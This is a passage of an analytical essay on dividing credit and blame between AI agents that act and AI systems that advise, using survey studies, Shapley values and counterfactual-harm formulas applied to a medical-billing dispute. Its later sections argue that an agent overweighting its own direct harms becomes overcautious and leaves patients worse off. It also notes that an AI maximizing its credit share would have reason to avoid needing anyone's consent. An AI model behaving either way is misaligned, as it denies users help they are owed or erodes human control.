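| Followed selfish advice | 37.79 | 35.74 |
| Gave to charity despite selfish advice | 17.99 | about 18.4 |
| Kept everything despite prosocial advice | 15.94 | about 16.6 |

When people followed the advice, evaluators gave slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI. The difference was statistically reliable but hardly matters in practice, at about 2.6 points for prosocial advice and 2.0 for selfish advice. The AI adviser's score was almost the same whether its advice led to a donation or to selfishness (first two rows). If a listener's free choice limits an adviser's share of a bad outcome, it seems to limit the adviser's share of a good outcome by about as much.

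That is modest support for the symmetry view about credit as share. It would be stronger if the study had included an AI that made the choice itself, since the symmetry view also requires such an AI to score higher. Leib and colleagues treat the measure as exploratory, and a score of 35 probably doesn't mean that people thought the AI had done 35% of the good. Evaluators gave the adviser 16 to 18 even when the decision-maker had done the opposite of what the adviser recommended, perhaps because they disliked the ends of the scale or held advisers responsible for giving advice at all.

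The scale also can't measure praise, because people could give points to the adviser only by taking them from the decision-maker. Leib and colleagues suggest that the question may have led people to think of responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided.

The experiment mainly measured punishment. Evaluators started with 70 points and could spend up to 20 of them, with each point taking three from the decision-maker. On average, they spent 5.41 points punishing someone who had acted selfishly without advice, 4.34 if the person had followed selfish advice, and 6.12 if the person had ignored prosocial advice. It made no difference whether the advice came from a human or an AI. Evaluators couldn't reward anyone or punish the adviser. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether people would pay less to reward a donor who followed an AI's suggestion than one who gave unprompted, though one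 might expect this by analogy.

### Advising compared with deciding

In the earliest relevant paper, *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, published before chatbots were in wide use, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) asked Americans about decisions to release defendants on bail. The cases were based on real defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a risk-assessment program called COMPAS had scored. In one study, 200 people judged human and AI advisers whose advice a judge had followed. In the other, 194 people judged human judges and an AI that made the decision itself. Each person saw eight cases, four with a human and four with an AI, and rated statements, such as that the AI "should be praised" for protecting the defendant's rights, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

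Human decision-makers got 0.461 points more praise than AI decision-makers. Human advisers got only 0.128 points more than AI advisers, which was too little to distinguish from zero. Blame did not differ reliably between humans and AI in either role. Lima and colleagues suggest that a human judge gets more praise than a human adviser because the judge controls what happens, while the adviser only influences it. They also suggest that people may find it inappropriate to praise an AI as they would a person.

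Lima and colleagues' results don't show that an AI loses credit, relative to a human, when it moves from advising to deciding. They tested the two roles in separate samples, and a clear gap in one sample but not the other isn't enough to show a real difference between the gaps. The observed difference was 0.333 points on a seven-point scale, and they didn't test whether chance could explain it. Mean praise was close to zero throughout, so on average participants had no strong feelings about praising anyone.

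The question here is whether the AI that decided got more praise than the AI that advised. Both gaps compare an AI with a human, so even a real difference between them would not answer it. Lima and colleagues randomly assigned people to the two studies, so the two AIs can in principle be compared, and the published coefficients allow a rough comparison. It covers a case in which the defendant gets bail and commits no new crime, and a participant who scores zero on the study's questionnaire about attitudes to AI. The AI adviser then gets about 0.64 points more praise than the AI decision-maker when the statement is about preventing crime, and 0.15 points more when it is about the defendant's rights. In cases that turned out badly, the AI adviser also gets slightly more blame, by about 0.3 and 0.1 points.

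These differences may well be noise, and they depend on how the questionnaire was scored, but they don't suggest that people praise an AI more for deciding than for advising. Attitudes could also have changed a great deal since 2021, now that many people use AI systems every day. Whether a released defendant commits another crime depends largely on the defendant, so even the AI that decides has less control over the result than an agent that corrects a line of code.

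### Who chose the plan

The evidence about what people respond to is better for harm. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in the UK and the US about an AI that hacks bank accounts for a user who wants money. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, participants rated the AI's blame at 47 out of 100 and the user's at 87. When the user had only asked for money and the AI chose hacking by itself, they rated the AI at 74 and the user at 50. Another 160 people read versions in which the AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. They rated the AI at 57 if it had specified the hacking, but at about 26 if it had only told the person to make money. Among AIs that carried out the hacking, choosing the method added about 26 points of blame (74 against 47). Among AIs that chose the method, carrying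 it out added about 16 (74 against 57). The second comparison is close to the harm-side asymmetry, but it compares separate groups of participants, and Carro and Lagnado didn't test it.

If praise followed the same pattern, credit would depend on who chose the plan as well as who carried it out. An agent that sends a letter the patient has already written carries out a plan it didn't choose, while an adviser that spots the wrong charge and works out the argument chooses the plan but leaves the patient to carry it out. In the hacking stories, the AI that only gave detailed instructions got somewhat more blame than the AI that only followed them (57 against 47). An adviser could therefore get more praise for a refund than an agent that only submitted the form. The filing agent in the $1,000 example both chooses the plan and carries it out, so it would get more praise than either.

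Other recent work doesn't settle how people assign credit for good outcomes. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with about 1,800 people on mistakes made by pairs of workers who process bank loans. People assigned a human worker 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the other member of the pair was an AI than when it was a human, apparently because they saw the AI as less autonomous. The studies didn't cover successes, so it is unclear whether the human would also get extra credit for a good loan. *Moral Behaviour Alters Impressions of Humans and AIs on Teams* does include ethical behavior by AI teammates, but its four studies measured how good, powerful and active the teammates seemed, not how much credit they deserved.

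### The missing experiment

Research lacks a single experiment that varies both whether the outcome is good or bad and whether the AI acts or advises. The hospital bill would be a poor story for it, because the patient both receives the refund and decides whether to follow the advice, so harmful advice would hurt the person who chose to act on it. The story needs a third party who is affected by the outcome but doesn't decide whether to follow the advice.

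Suppose an AI works with the bookkeeper of a company that has a hardship fund for former workers. In the good version, the AI discovers that a former worker named Dana qualifies for a $1,000 grant that nobody has told her about, and she receives it. In the bad version, the AI finds a technicality that lets the company cancel a $1,000 grant it had promised her, and she loses it. Each version would come in three forms:

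- The AI has standing permission to change the fund's records, and makes the change itself.
- The AI proposes the change, the bookkeeper approves it, and the AI makes it.
- The AI proposes the change and explains how to make it, and the bookkeeper makes it.

The middle form is included because the other two differ both in who makes the decision and in who carries it out. When the AI only advises, a person does both. If praise falls as soon as the bookkeeper has to approve the change, people care about who made the decision. If praise falls only when the bookkeeper makes the change by hand, they care about who carried it out.

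Everything else should stay the same. In every version, the AI finds the opportunity, has the same goal and does about the same amount of work. Participants should also learn that the bookkeeper accepts nearly all of the AI's proposals, so that an advising AI can foresee the outcome about as well as an acting one. A pilot study would have to check that people find the gain as good as the loss is bad. If losing a promised $1,000 seems worse, the amounts may need to differ. A second set of participants could read the same stories about a human consultant, bringing the total to 12 versions, to test whether any difference is specific to AI.

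The experiment should measure the three kinds of credit separately. For praise and blame, participants would rate the AI and the bookkeeper on separate scales from 0 to 100, so that praising one doesn't reduce the praise available for the other. The scales should match across outcomes, as in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), where the prompts to language models playing a game use the same scale for credit after a win and blame after a loss. For share, participants would divide 100 points among everyone involved, as in the study by Leib and colleagues, but with more than two parties allowed.

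Directness weight is harder to measure, because ratings don't translate into dollars. A better method would be to have participants imagine that the company can install only one of two systems, which cost the same and are equally reliable. One pays $1,000 in grants directly, and the other advises the bookkeeper on which grants to pay. Participants would then say how much the second system would have to deliver to be equally worth installing. An answer of $1,200 would imply a directness weight of 1.2 for benefits.

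If ordinary people hold one of the three views about a given kind of credit, their answers should look roughly like this:

| View | Advised grants that match $1,000 paid directly | Praise when Dana gains | Blame when Dana loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | More than $1,000 | More for the AI that acts | More for the AI that acts |
| Equal weight | $1,000 | The same | The same, or more for the AI that acts |
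| Advice-first | Less than $1,000 | More for the AI that advises | No prediction |

The table does not include the question about shares because the answers would not distinguish between the views. The blame column is mainly a check on whether people show the harm-side asymmetry in this case. If they don't blame the acting AI more than the advising one, there is no asymmetry in blame for praise to match.

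Defenders of the advice-first view could fairly object that this story is biased against their view, because the advice goes to the bookkeeper and Dana learns and chooses nothing in any version. Two more good versions would address this: one in which the AI applies for the grant on Dana's behalf with her permission, and one in which it explains the rules and she applies herself. Researchers could also tell half of the participants that Dana later used what she had learned to claim another grant. If participants preferred the adviser only when told this, they would be valuing the extra grant, not the choice or the skill itself.

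Showing some participants one version and others all of them would also be useful, because comparing cases changed how people judged the drug company. If participants' preference for the acting AI disappeared when they compared the versions, it would be weak support for building that preference into an AI.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. If acting adds 0.3 standard deviations to blame and nothing to praise, detecting that difference 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance threshold would take about 350 people per version, or 1,400 for the four versions that compare acting on standing permission with advising. Lima and colleagues had about 200 people for each role. The researchers would also have to decide in advance how small a difference in praise counts as none, because failing to find a difference isn't enough to show that people hold the equal-weight view.

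## How much of a good outcome is due to the AI?

Asking people to divide 100 points would show how they divide credit for Dana's grant, but not whether they divide it correctly. Economists and computer scientists have proposed formulas for credit as share, which calculate how much each party contributed to an outcome.

Suppose the patient with the wrong $1,000 charge has a 20% chance of getting it removed when acting alone, a 50% chance with an AI's advice, and a 90% chance if the AI files the dispute. The expected refund is then $200, $500 or $900, respectively.

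### What the AI adds

The simplest measure is the AI's counterfactual contribution, which is the value of the outcome with its help minus the value without it. That is $300 for advice ($500 − $200) and $700 for filing ($900 − $200). *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* quotes William MacAskill's defense of measuring good this way: "What matters is not who does good but whether good is done."

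Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, developed this idea into separate formulas for benefit and harm. They compare what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action, such as doing nothing:

- Benefit = max(0, value of what happened − value under the default action)
- Harm = max(0, value under the default action − value of what happened)

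Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the formulas average over the possibilities. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the expected gain from taking the action instead of the default.

Measuring benefit and harm separately is useful because help can leave some people worse off. Suppose that 20 out of 100 patients would win their cases alone, and that a filing agent wins 90 cases but loses five of those 20. It then benefits 75 patients and harms five, for an average benefit of $750 and an average harm of $50. The difference is still $700. The success rates alone would not reveal the five patients who were harmed. Richens and colleagues make the same point with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while the other cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80%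 recovery rate, but with the second, 10% of all patients die who would have lived without treatment.

If the AI's help never backfires, the formulas can also be used after the refund has arrived. Out of 100 patients who get advice, 50 win, and 30 of those needed the advice to win, so the expected benefit to a patient who has won is $600. If the agent files for them instead, 90 win, and 70 of those needed the agent, so the expected benefit to a winner is about $778.

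The result depends heavily on which default action we compare against. Filing adds $700 compared with doing nothing, but only $400 compared with advising. Richens and colleagues discuss a woman who doesn't give a man a set of golf clubs. Normally she fails to benefit him, but if she is a shop clerk and he has already paid for the clubs, she harms him. Likewise, an AI that only gives advice might benefit most patients but harm one who has paid for a filing service.

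In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) use a default level of well-being instead of a default action, and they allow different defaults for harm and benefit. If guests at a child's birthday party normally bring gifts worth $15 to $20, a cheaper gift is a harm, a more expensive one is a benefit, and a gift in between is neither. On this approach, if the patient's default is not owing the wrongful $1,000, the refund isn't a benefit, because it only restores the default. Advising could even be harmful, since Beckers and colleagues compare an action with all of its alternatives. If filing wins whenever advice would, 40 in every 100 patients lose with advice but would have won with filing, so the expected harm of advising is $400 per patient. Harm and benefit can therefore be asymmetric because of where the defaults lie, regardless of whether the AI or the patient sends the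 letter.

### Dividing the refund

Counterfactual contributions don't have to add up to the total. Without the patient there would be no dispute, so the patient's contribution is $500 when the AI advises. Adding the AI's $300 gives $800, although the expected refund is $500. When the AI files, the two contributions add up to $1,600 for an expected refund of $900. The sum can also be too small. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who each invented calculus. Either would have invented it without the other, so each one's counterfactual contribution is zero.

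The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, avoids both problems. It imagines the parties joining one at a time, works out how much each adds on joining, and averages over every possible order:

Shapley value of party i = sum over all groups S without i of [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of parties, s is the number in group S, and v is the expected refund a group could get by itself. With two parties, the formula averages what the AI adds if it joins first and what it adds if it joins after the patient. If the AI can achieve nothing without the patient's authorization, its value is ½ × $0 + ½ × ($500 − $200) = $150 for advice and ½ × $0 + ½ × ($900 − $200) = $350 for filing. The patient's value is ½ × $200 + ½ × $500 = $350 with advice and ½ × $200 + ½ × $900 = $550 with filing.

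| | AI advises | AI files |
|---|---|---|
| Expected refund | $500 | $900 |
| AI's counterfactual contribution | $300 | $700 |
| AI's Shapley value | $150 | $350 |
| Patient's Shapley value | $350 | $550 |

The Shapley value credits the patient with $200 more when the AI files, even though the patient does less. Filing adds $400 to the expected refund, and the formula splits this equally because it requires both the agent's work and the patient's permission. As a proportion of the total, the patient's share falls from 70% to 61%. The formula gives the patient credit for being indispensable but ignores effort, such as the evening they spend writing a letter when the AI only advises.

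The Shapley value is a poor measure of moral credit. If the filing agent didn't need permission, its Shapley value would rise from $350 to $800 and the patient's would fall to $100. An AI that tried to maximize its own share would therefore have a reason to avoid needing anyone's consent. The shares also depend on who counts as a party. If the calculation includes the billing clerk who has to approve the refund, the filing agent's value drops from $350 to $233, even though it has done the same work.

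In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) use the Shapley value to divide a group's blame. They point out that it is the only method that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the total, renaming the parties changes nothing, and a party that contributes more to every group never gets a smaller share. They also take account of what people would have given up by acting differently. In one example, a committee fails to pass a good bill, and a member who voted against it gets a blame score of 0.120 if she would have given up 500 units by switching, but only 0.073 if she would have given up 2,000. A similar measure of credit would presumably be higher for a helper who gave up more.

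Some outcomes may not be divisible into separate contributions. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher David Cooper's comparison with a delicious stew, whose flavor comes from the combination of ingredients rather than a definite amount from each. A letter that works because it combines the AI's legal argument with the patient's account of the hospital visit may be like that.

Sempere recommends that people maximize their Shapley values instead of their counterfactual contributions. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $1,000. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units of good, or each fund a separate project worth 10. If both join the first project, each has a counterfactual contribution of 15, although separate projects would do 20 units of good in total. Their Shapley values in the joint project are only 7.5 each, so under Sempere's rule they would choose the separate projects.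 But if Bob has already committed his money to the joint project, Alice does 15 units of good by joining him and only 10 by funding a separate project, so she would choose wrongly if she followed the rule. An agent deciding whether to file or advise should likewise compare the expected refunds of $900 and $500, not its own shares of them.

Developers use such shares to train AI systems. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes a team in which a planning agent directs several worker agents. A worker's credit is the team's reward minus the reward the team would have earned without that worker's part. The planner's credit is the average of the workers' credits multiplied by a constant, with any negative credit counted as zero. This formula therefore rewards the planner for the workers' useful work but doesn't penalize it for damage they do. Developers have to choose the constant because the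 Shapley value doesn't determine how much to raise or lower the credit for indirect help.

### Responsibility for a particular refund

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the party's action. These degrees aren't shares of a fixed total. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1, because changing one vote would reverse the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

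If a patient would have lost the dispute alone, the AI has a degree of 1 whether it filed the dispute or gave the advice that won it. The patient's decision to dispute the charge also has a degree of 1, but the refund's dependence on that decision does not lower the adviser's degree.

Credit is harder to assign when the patient would have won anyway. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 if the outcome depends on her only when Billy doesn't throw. It is 1 if the calculation can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. Billy's degree of responsibility is 0 once the model records whose rock hit first.

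Before acting, an AI doesn't know which kind of patient it is helping. Chockler and Halpern handle this uncertainty by averaging the degree of responsibility over the possible situations. They call the average a degree of blame, but the same calculation can be used for good outcomes. If the AI's responsibility is 1 for patients who need its help to win and 1/2 for those who would have won anyway, the average is 0.3 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.4 for advice and 0.7 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.8 for filing.

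There is some evidence that people assign responsibility this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports an experiment by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's model was better than a simple counterfactual model at predicting how participants assigned responsibility to group members. But the model leaves out intentions and alternative actions by design, so a high degree of responsibility is not a reason for praise.

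### When advice works as well as action

On all of these measures, the AI got more credit for filing than for advising because filing made the refund more likely. A designer who added a bonus for directness would be counting that advantage twice. Multiplying the AI's $700 by 1.5, for instance, would raise its credit to $1,050 without making the patient any more likely to get the money. A bonus could make sense as a rough substitute for unmeasured success rates, but the designer should drop it once the rates are known.

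If advice also worked 90% of the time, then whether the AI filed or advised, its counterfactual contribution would be $700, its Shapley value $350, and its average degree of responsibility 0.8. Someone who still thinks the filing agent deserves a larger share must be counting something else, most likely the amount of work each party did.

The Shapley value can account for this if the patient's decision to dispute the charge and the patient's writing and calling count as separate contributions. A refund then requires both if the AI only advises, but just the decision if the AI files the dispute.

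| Success rate of 90% either way | AI advises | AI files |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $233 | $383 |
| Patient's decision to dispute | $333 | $483 |
| Patient's writing and calling | $333 | $33 |

The filing agent's value is now $150 higher than the adviser's. This is a defensible version of the symmetry view about share, since the adviser left more of the work to someone else. It doesn't support the symmetry view about weight, because the expected refund is $900 in both columns.

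The size of the gap also depends on an arbitrary choice about how to divide up the work. Sempere describes a charity whose reminders lead another 500,000 people to use a government's vaccination program. The charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one party, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary. Separating the AI's work into finding the error, choosing the argument and writing the letter would similarly change its total. Detailed records of who did what would not settle how much credit each party deserves. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a position paper on human–AI collaboration, points out that a record of an AI's influence can't determine whether that influence should reduce a person's professional credit.

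One could instead measure directness itself, using a version of Richens and colleagues' formulas that counts only the effects that travel along chosen causal paths. If it excludes effects that pass through the patient's actions, the adviser's benefit is zero and the filing agent's is still $700. But if it also excludes effects that pass through the billing clerk's decision, the filing agent's benefit is zero too. Someone has to decide which steps make a benefit indirect before the formula can measure the direct benefit, and the formula gives no reason to value a direct benefit more than an indirect one.

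### Advice the patient could have found elsewhere

Suppose that, without the AI, the patient would have found the same advice in a free online guide. The AI's advice then adds nothing, because the patient would have had a 50% chance anyway, but filing still adds $400.

But the patient did use the AI's advice. In Unruh's terms, the AI causally contributed to the refund without changing how likely it was. Similarly, Anne empties Mary's cookie jar even if Joe would have eaten the cookies had she not.

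The Shapley value gives a poor answer in this case. With the guide as a third party, the patient is credited with $400 and the AI and the guide with $50 each, although nobody opened the guide. In Sempere's example of a job with three equally qualified applicants, the two who aren't hired also get credit. If the work is worth 100 units, the employer gets 75 and each applicant gets 8.33. That may be a sensible way to value having several candidates, but it doesn't show who did the work. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the AI is in Suzy's position and the guide is in Billy's, so the guide gets no credit.

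Richens and colleagues' method can also separate what an agent contributes to an outcome from the difference it makes overall. In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. Bob is no worse off overall, but Alice harms him if we ignore her effect on what Eve does. By the same method, the AI's benefit is again $300 if we ignore its effect on whether the patient finds the guide.

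Which figure to use depends on the kind of credit. For harm, Unruh finds no good reason to think that either making a difference or contributing always matters more. For benefits, a designer choosing a weight should care about the difference the AI makes, because helping patients who would have won anyway takes time away from those who would have lost. Contribution seems more relevant to the AI's share of the credit and to praise. A swimmer has good reason to thank the lifeguard who pulled them out, even if a second lifeguard was about to dive in.

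Designers should still be careful about assuming that someone else will help. Friedenberg and Halpern describe a lake with 100 fishermen, where the fish will die out if ten of the fishermen overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, concludes that his own catch makes no difference, and overfishes too. Together they wipe out the fish, although each one's counterfactual contribution is close to zero. Similarly, if every AI company stopped explaining medical bills because other companies were already explaining them, patients could end up with no advice.

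### Advice that thousands of people use

Advice can also be worth much more than the $300 it adds for one patient. If an AI writes a guide to disputing bills and 10,000 patients use it with the same success, the guide adds $3 million to their expected refunds. Even if only three patients use it, it adds $900, which is more than the $700 added by filing one dispute.

An agent can also file thousands of disputes, so the comparison depends on cost. Suppose each filing costs $5 in computing and writing the guide costs $5 once. With $5,000, a developer could file 1,000 disputes and add $700,000, or publish the guide and add $3 million. The guide does better because copying it costs almost nothing. Defenders of the advice-first view can cite this result, but it doesn't show that a dollar recovered through advice is worth more than a dollar recovered by an agent. An error in the guide would be copied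 too, and thousands of patients could lose their refunds.

As advice spreads, the AI's share can shrink while its contribution stays the same. If a patient sees the guide only because someone reposted it on a forum, the person who reposted it becomes a third necessary party. The AI's Shapley value then falls from $150 to $100 per patient, but each patient would still lose $300 without the AI.

The developer can provide both kinds of help. After publishing the guide, it would have enough money left to file for 999 of the readers. Each filing would add $400 instead of $700, because those patients already have a 50% chance, and the total would be about $3.4 million. A second AI that gave the same readers the same explanation would add nothing.

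## What happens if an AI agent gives extra weight to direct harms but not to direct benefits?

A patient wrongly charged $1,000 can lose more than that if the dispute is botched. Suppose an AI that files the dispute has a 5% chance of making a $4,000 mistake, such as accidentally withdrawing a valid insurance claim. Suppose also that the patient has a 2% chance of making the same mistake when filing on the AI's advice and, for simplicity, no chance when acting alone.

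Filing adds $700 to the patient's expected refund and advising adds $300, measured by counterfactual contribution (the difference the AI makes). Mistakes cost an average of $200 if the AI files (5% × $4,000) and $80 if it advises (2% × $4,000). Filing is therefore worth $500 overall and advising is worth $220.

A designer who accepts the harm-side asymmetry might have the agent multiply any harm it causes directly by a directness weight, w. When the agent only advises, harm from the patient's mistakes comes through the patient's own choices, so the agent counts it at face value. Filing then scores $700 − w × $200, and advice still scores $220. The scores are equal when w is 2.4, and above that the agent advises. With a weight of 3, filing scores only $100, so the agent advises, which leaves the patient $280 worse off on average than filing would. If the patient is too ill to write letters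 and can't use advice, the agent would still file at a weight of 3, but above 3.5 it would do nothing.

The damage depends on how reliable the agent is. Filing is the better option whenever the agent's risk of error is below 12%. If the agent gives direct harms a weight of 3, it files only when the risk is below 4%, so it fails to file for many patients when it should.

### Weighting direct benefits too

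Defenders of the symmetry view can remedy this by multiplying direct benefits by the same number as direct harms, but the agent will then sometimes file when it should advise. With a 5% risk of error and a weight of 2 on both, filing scores $1,000 and the agent correctly files. If the risk is 14%, mistakes cost $560 on average, so filing is worth only $140 and the agent should advise. Doubling both the direct harm and the direct benefit raises filing's score to $280, above the $220 for advice, so the agent files. The patient is then $80 worse off on average than if the agent had advised.

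| Weight on what the agent does itself | Score for filing with a 5% risk of error | Score for filing with a 14% risk of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500, so it files | $140, so it advises |
| Harm × 2 | $300, so it files | −$420, so it advises |
| Harm × 3 | $100, so it advises and costs the patient $280 | −$980, so it advises |
| Harm and benefit × 2 | $1,000, so it files | $280, so it files and costs the patient $80 |

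Giving extra weight only to direct harms can therefore make an agent act too little, while giving it to direct benefits as well can make the agent act too much. The first error is worse in this example. With a weight of 2 on harm alone, the agent advises when it should file if its risk of error is between 6% and 12%, at a cost of up to $240. With a weight of 2 on both, it files when it should advise if the risk is between 12% and 14.75%, at a cost of up to $110. The second error would be worse if advice were worth more than half of the $700 that filing adds.

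The symmetric weight goes wrong because it doubles the whole $700, including the $300 the patient would have gained from advice. The agent could instead weight only the difference between filing and advising. With a 14% risk of error, filing adds $400 to the refund and $480 to the cost of mistakes, so it is $80 worse than advising, and doubling both figures leaves it worse. But then the weight never changes the choice, so there would be little point in having it.

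With one-sided weighting, too, the agent's decision depends on the baseline as well as the weight. At a 5% risk of error, filing adds $400 to the refund and $120 to the cost of mistakes, compared with advising. If the agent triples only the $120, filing still comes out $40 ahead, so the agent files. With the same weight of 3, it chose to advise when it compared both options with the patient acting alone.

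### Irreversible mistakes, consent and copies

One reason to weight direct harm more heavily is that an agent can often act later but may be unable to undo an action. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones. In one example, a user asks an assistant to delete old promotional emails and unsubscribe from unread newsletters. OpenAI wants the assistant to offer to archive the emails instead, and to show the user the list of newsletters before unsubscribing.

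That caution costs the user almost nothing, whereas advising the patient instead of filing costs $280. Harms can also be irreversible without being direct. A patient who follows advice can withdraw an insurance claim just as permanently as an agent can, and the deadline for disputing a charge may pass while the agent holds back. If $4,000 is already the full cost of an irreversible mistake, tripling it counts the irreversibility twice.

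Consent provides a better argument, because a patient who reads the AI's advice and sends a letter has chosen to take the 2% risk, while an agent that files without asking takes a 5% risk with someone else's money. Defenders of the imposition view would find that especially hard to justify. But the patient can accept the agent's risk too, if the agent explains it. OpenAI wants assistants and users to agree on a "scope of autonomy" that covers which tasks the assistant may pursue, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. Before booking a trip to London, for example, the assistant confirms the dates and a budget of $4,000. It may not go beyond the agreed scope even if that seems to be in the user's best interest.

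An agreement of this kind, which requires permission before filing, avoids two problems with a weight of 3. Under that weight, a large enough benefit would justify filing without permission, and a patient who had knowingly accepted the risk and asked the agent to file would still get only advice. But the agreement doesn't protect third parties, and the case for extra weight is stronger when a mistake would harm someone who never agreed to the risk.

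Another argument is that copies of the same AI can all make the same error. Suppose an agent files for 10,000 patients. If each filing has an independent 5% chance of going wrong, about 500 patients will lose $4,000 each, for a total of $2 million. But if there is a 5% chance that every copy has the same flaw, then either nobody loses anything or all 10,000 patients do, for a total of $40 million. The average loss is $2 million in both cases, but a developer could probably compensate 500 patients and might go bankrupt compensating 10,000. It is reasonable to give up some benefit to avoid that risk.

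But an overly cautious agent also repeats its mistake with every patient. Using a weight of 3 for all 10,000 patients would cost them $2.8 million on average. Flawed advice can also reach thousands of people, so the risk of repeated errors is a reason to check any widely used system, not only one that acts. A shared flaw should show up in the first few hundred cases, so starting with a small number of patients may protect them better than a permanent weight.

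### Is harm in general weightier than benefit?

Irreversibility, consent and copying are practical reasons for caution, but a one-sided weight might also express the moral principle that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to provide an equal benefit. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) calls this the harm–benefit asymmetry and credits Shelly Kagan with showing that common moral judgments depend on it. In a case from Philippa Foot, a driver is hurrying to save five people from the rising tide and can reach them in time only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think the driver must stop. The idea that doing harm is worse than allowing it doesn't fully explain this judgment, because the driver who continues also actively saves five people. The judgment also requires the reason not to kill one person to outweigh the reason to save five.

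Symmetric weights get this case badly wrong. If the driver triples both direct harms and direct benefits, the five lives saved count as 15 and the one lost as three, so the case for driving on becomes stronger than it was without weights. Weighting direct harms alone would stop the driver only if the weight were greater than 5. An agent with a weight that high would never file a billing dispute with a 5% risk of error, even for a patient who couldn't use advice. With a weight of 6, the driver could still kill one person to save seven.

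So a single number is a poor way to express the prohibition on killing. A designer would do better to use firm rules for the gravest harms and weigh lesser ones, such as a lost insurance claim, more or less normally. OpenAI combines the two approaches. Its models have fixed rules against contributing to catastrophic risks or directly causing physical harm. For side effects, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists several considerations, including whether an action is reversible and proportionate, for models to balance against finishing the task quickly and effectively.

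Bradley (2012), in *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating*, doubts that there is a general asymmetry between harming and benefiting, calling one "difficult to defend". Bradley mainly argues against the popular view that we have a strong reason not to create someone who will be badly off, but no strong reason to create someone who will be well off. Bradley argues that this view conflicts with a plausible principle about irrelevant alternatives, which says roughly that adding an option shouldn't change how the existing ones compare.

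If Bradley is right, a designer can't justify giving extra weight only to direct harms just by saying that harm matters more than benefit. But the billing agent doesn't treat harm in general as weightier. It gives extra weight only to its own mistakes and counts the advised patient's at face value. Its designer could defend this narrower principle by appealing to the imposition view, or to practical reasons for caution that don't depend on any deep difference between harm and benefit.

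### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen's worry about unforeseeable harm is a more specific problem for one-sided weights. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilizes the egg, and therefore which child is born. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a result of the drive. The drive will eventually cause some fatal car accidents and prevent others, and the driver has no reason to expect it to cause more deaths than it prevents.

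MacAskill and Mogensen compare everyday actions to rolling a pair of enchanted dice. The roller gets $1 for certain. A total below the average saves a life, and any other total kills someone. Rolling would be wrong on ordinary moral views, because a chance of saving a life doesn't make up for a chance of killing. But if that is why rolling is wrong, then driving to the supermarket and almost everything else we do seem wrong too, and we ought to do as little as possible.

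The two philosophers regard this conclusion as absurd and use it to challenge the asymmetries that lead to it. They think anyone who keeps those asymmetries should accept that we must devote our lives to improving the very long-term future, since only actions with that aim could have expected benefits large enough to compete with the unforeseeable harms.

An agent that gives extra weight only to harms faces a small version of the problem. Suppose that filing a dispute causes unforeseeable harms and benefits worth an average of $50 each. These would normally cancel, but if the agent multiplies harms by 3, they count as $150 against $50 of benefits, which lowers filing's score from $100 to zero. The real figures could be far larger than $50, in which case the agent would never file anything.

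Giving direct benefits the same extra weight as direct harms avoids this problem, since unforeseeable harms and benefits would still cancel out. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this solution because it can imply that you should save one person yourself rather than let someone else save five. Suppose you have one vial of a drug and can either use it to save one person or let someone else use it to save five people you cannot reach. You should clearly let the other person have it. But if doing good counts for more than allowing good by as much as killing counts for more than letting die, you should save the one yourself.

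This is a serious objection to full symmetry, and leaving the vial for someone else is fairly similar to helping through advice. But the objection doesn't by itself rule out a small bonus for direct benefits. An agent with a directness weight of 1.2 would still give up the vial, because saving one person itself would count as 1.2 and letting five be saved would count as 5. The problem returns with larger numbers, though, because the same agent would save ten people itself (10 × 1.2 = 12) instead of letting someone else save 11.

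A defender of one-sided weighting might reply that most of the distant effects of a billing dispute pass through other people's choices. The agent would then give the harms among these effects no extra weight, and the harms and benefits would cancel out. MacAskill and Mogensen answer a similar reply with the case of an arms trader who could sell weapons to a brutal dictatorship. The trader should refuse, even though the dictator would then buy the weapons from a competitor. MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that people can do harm, in the morally important sense, through someone else's voluntary actions.

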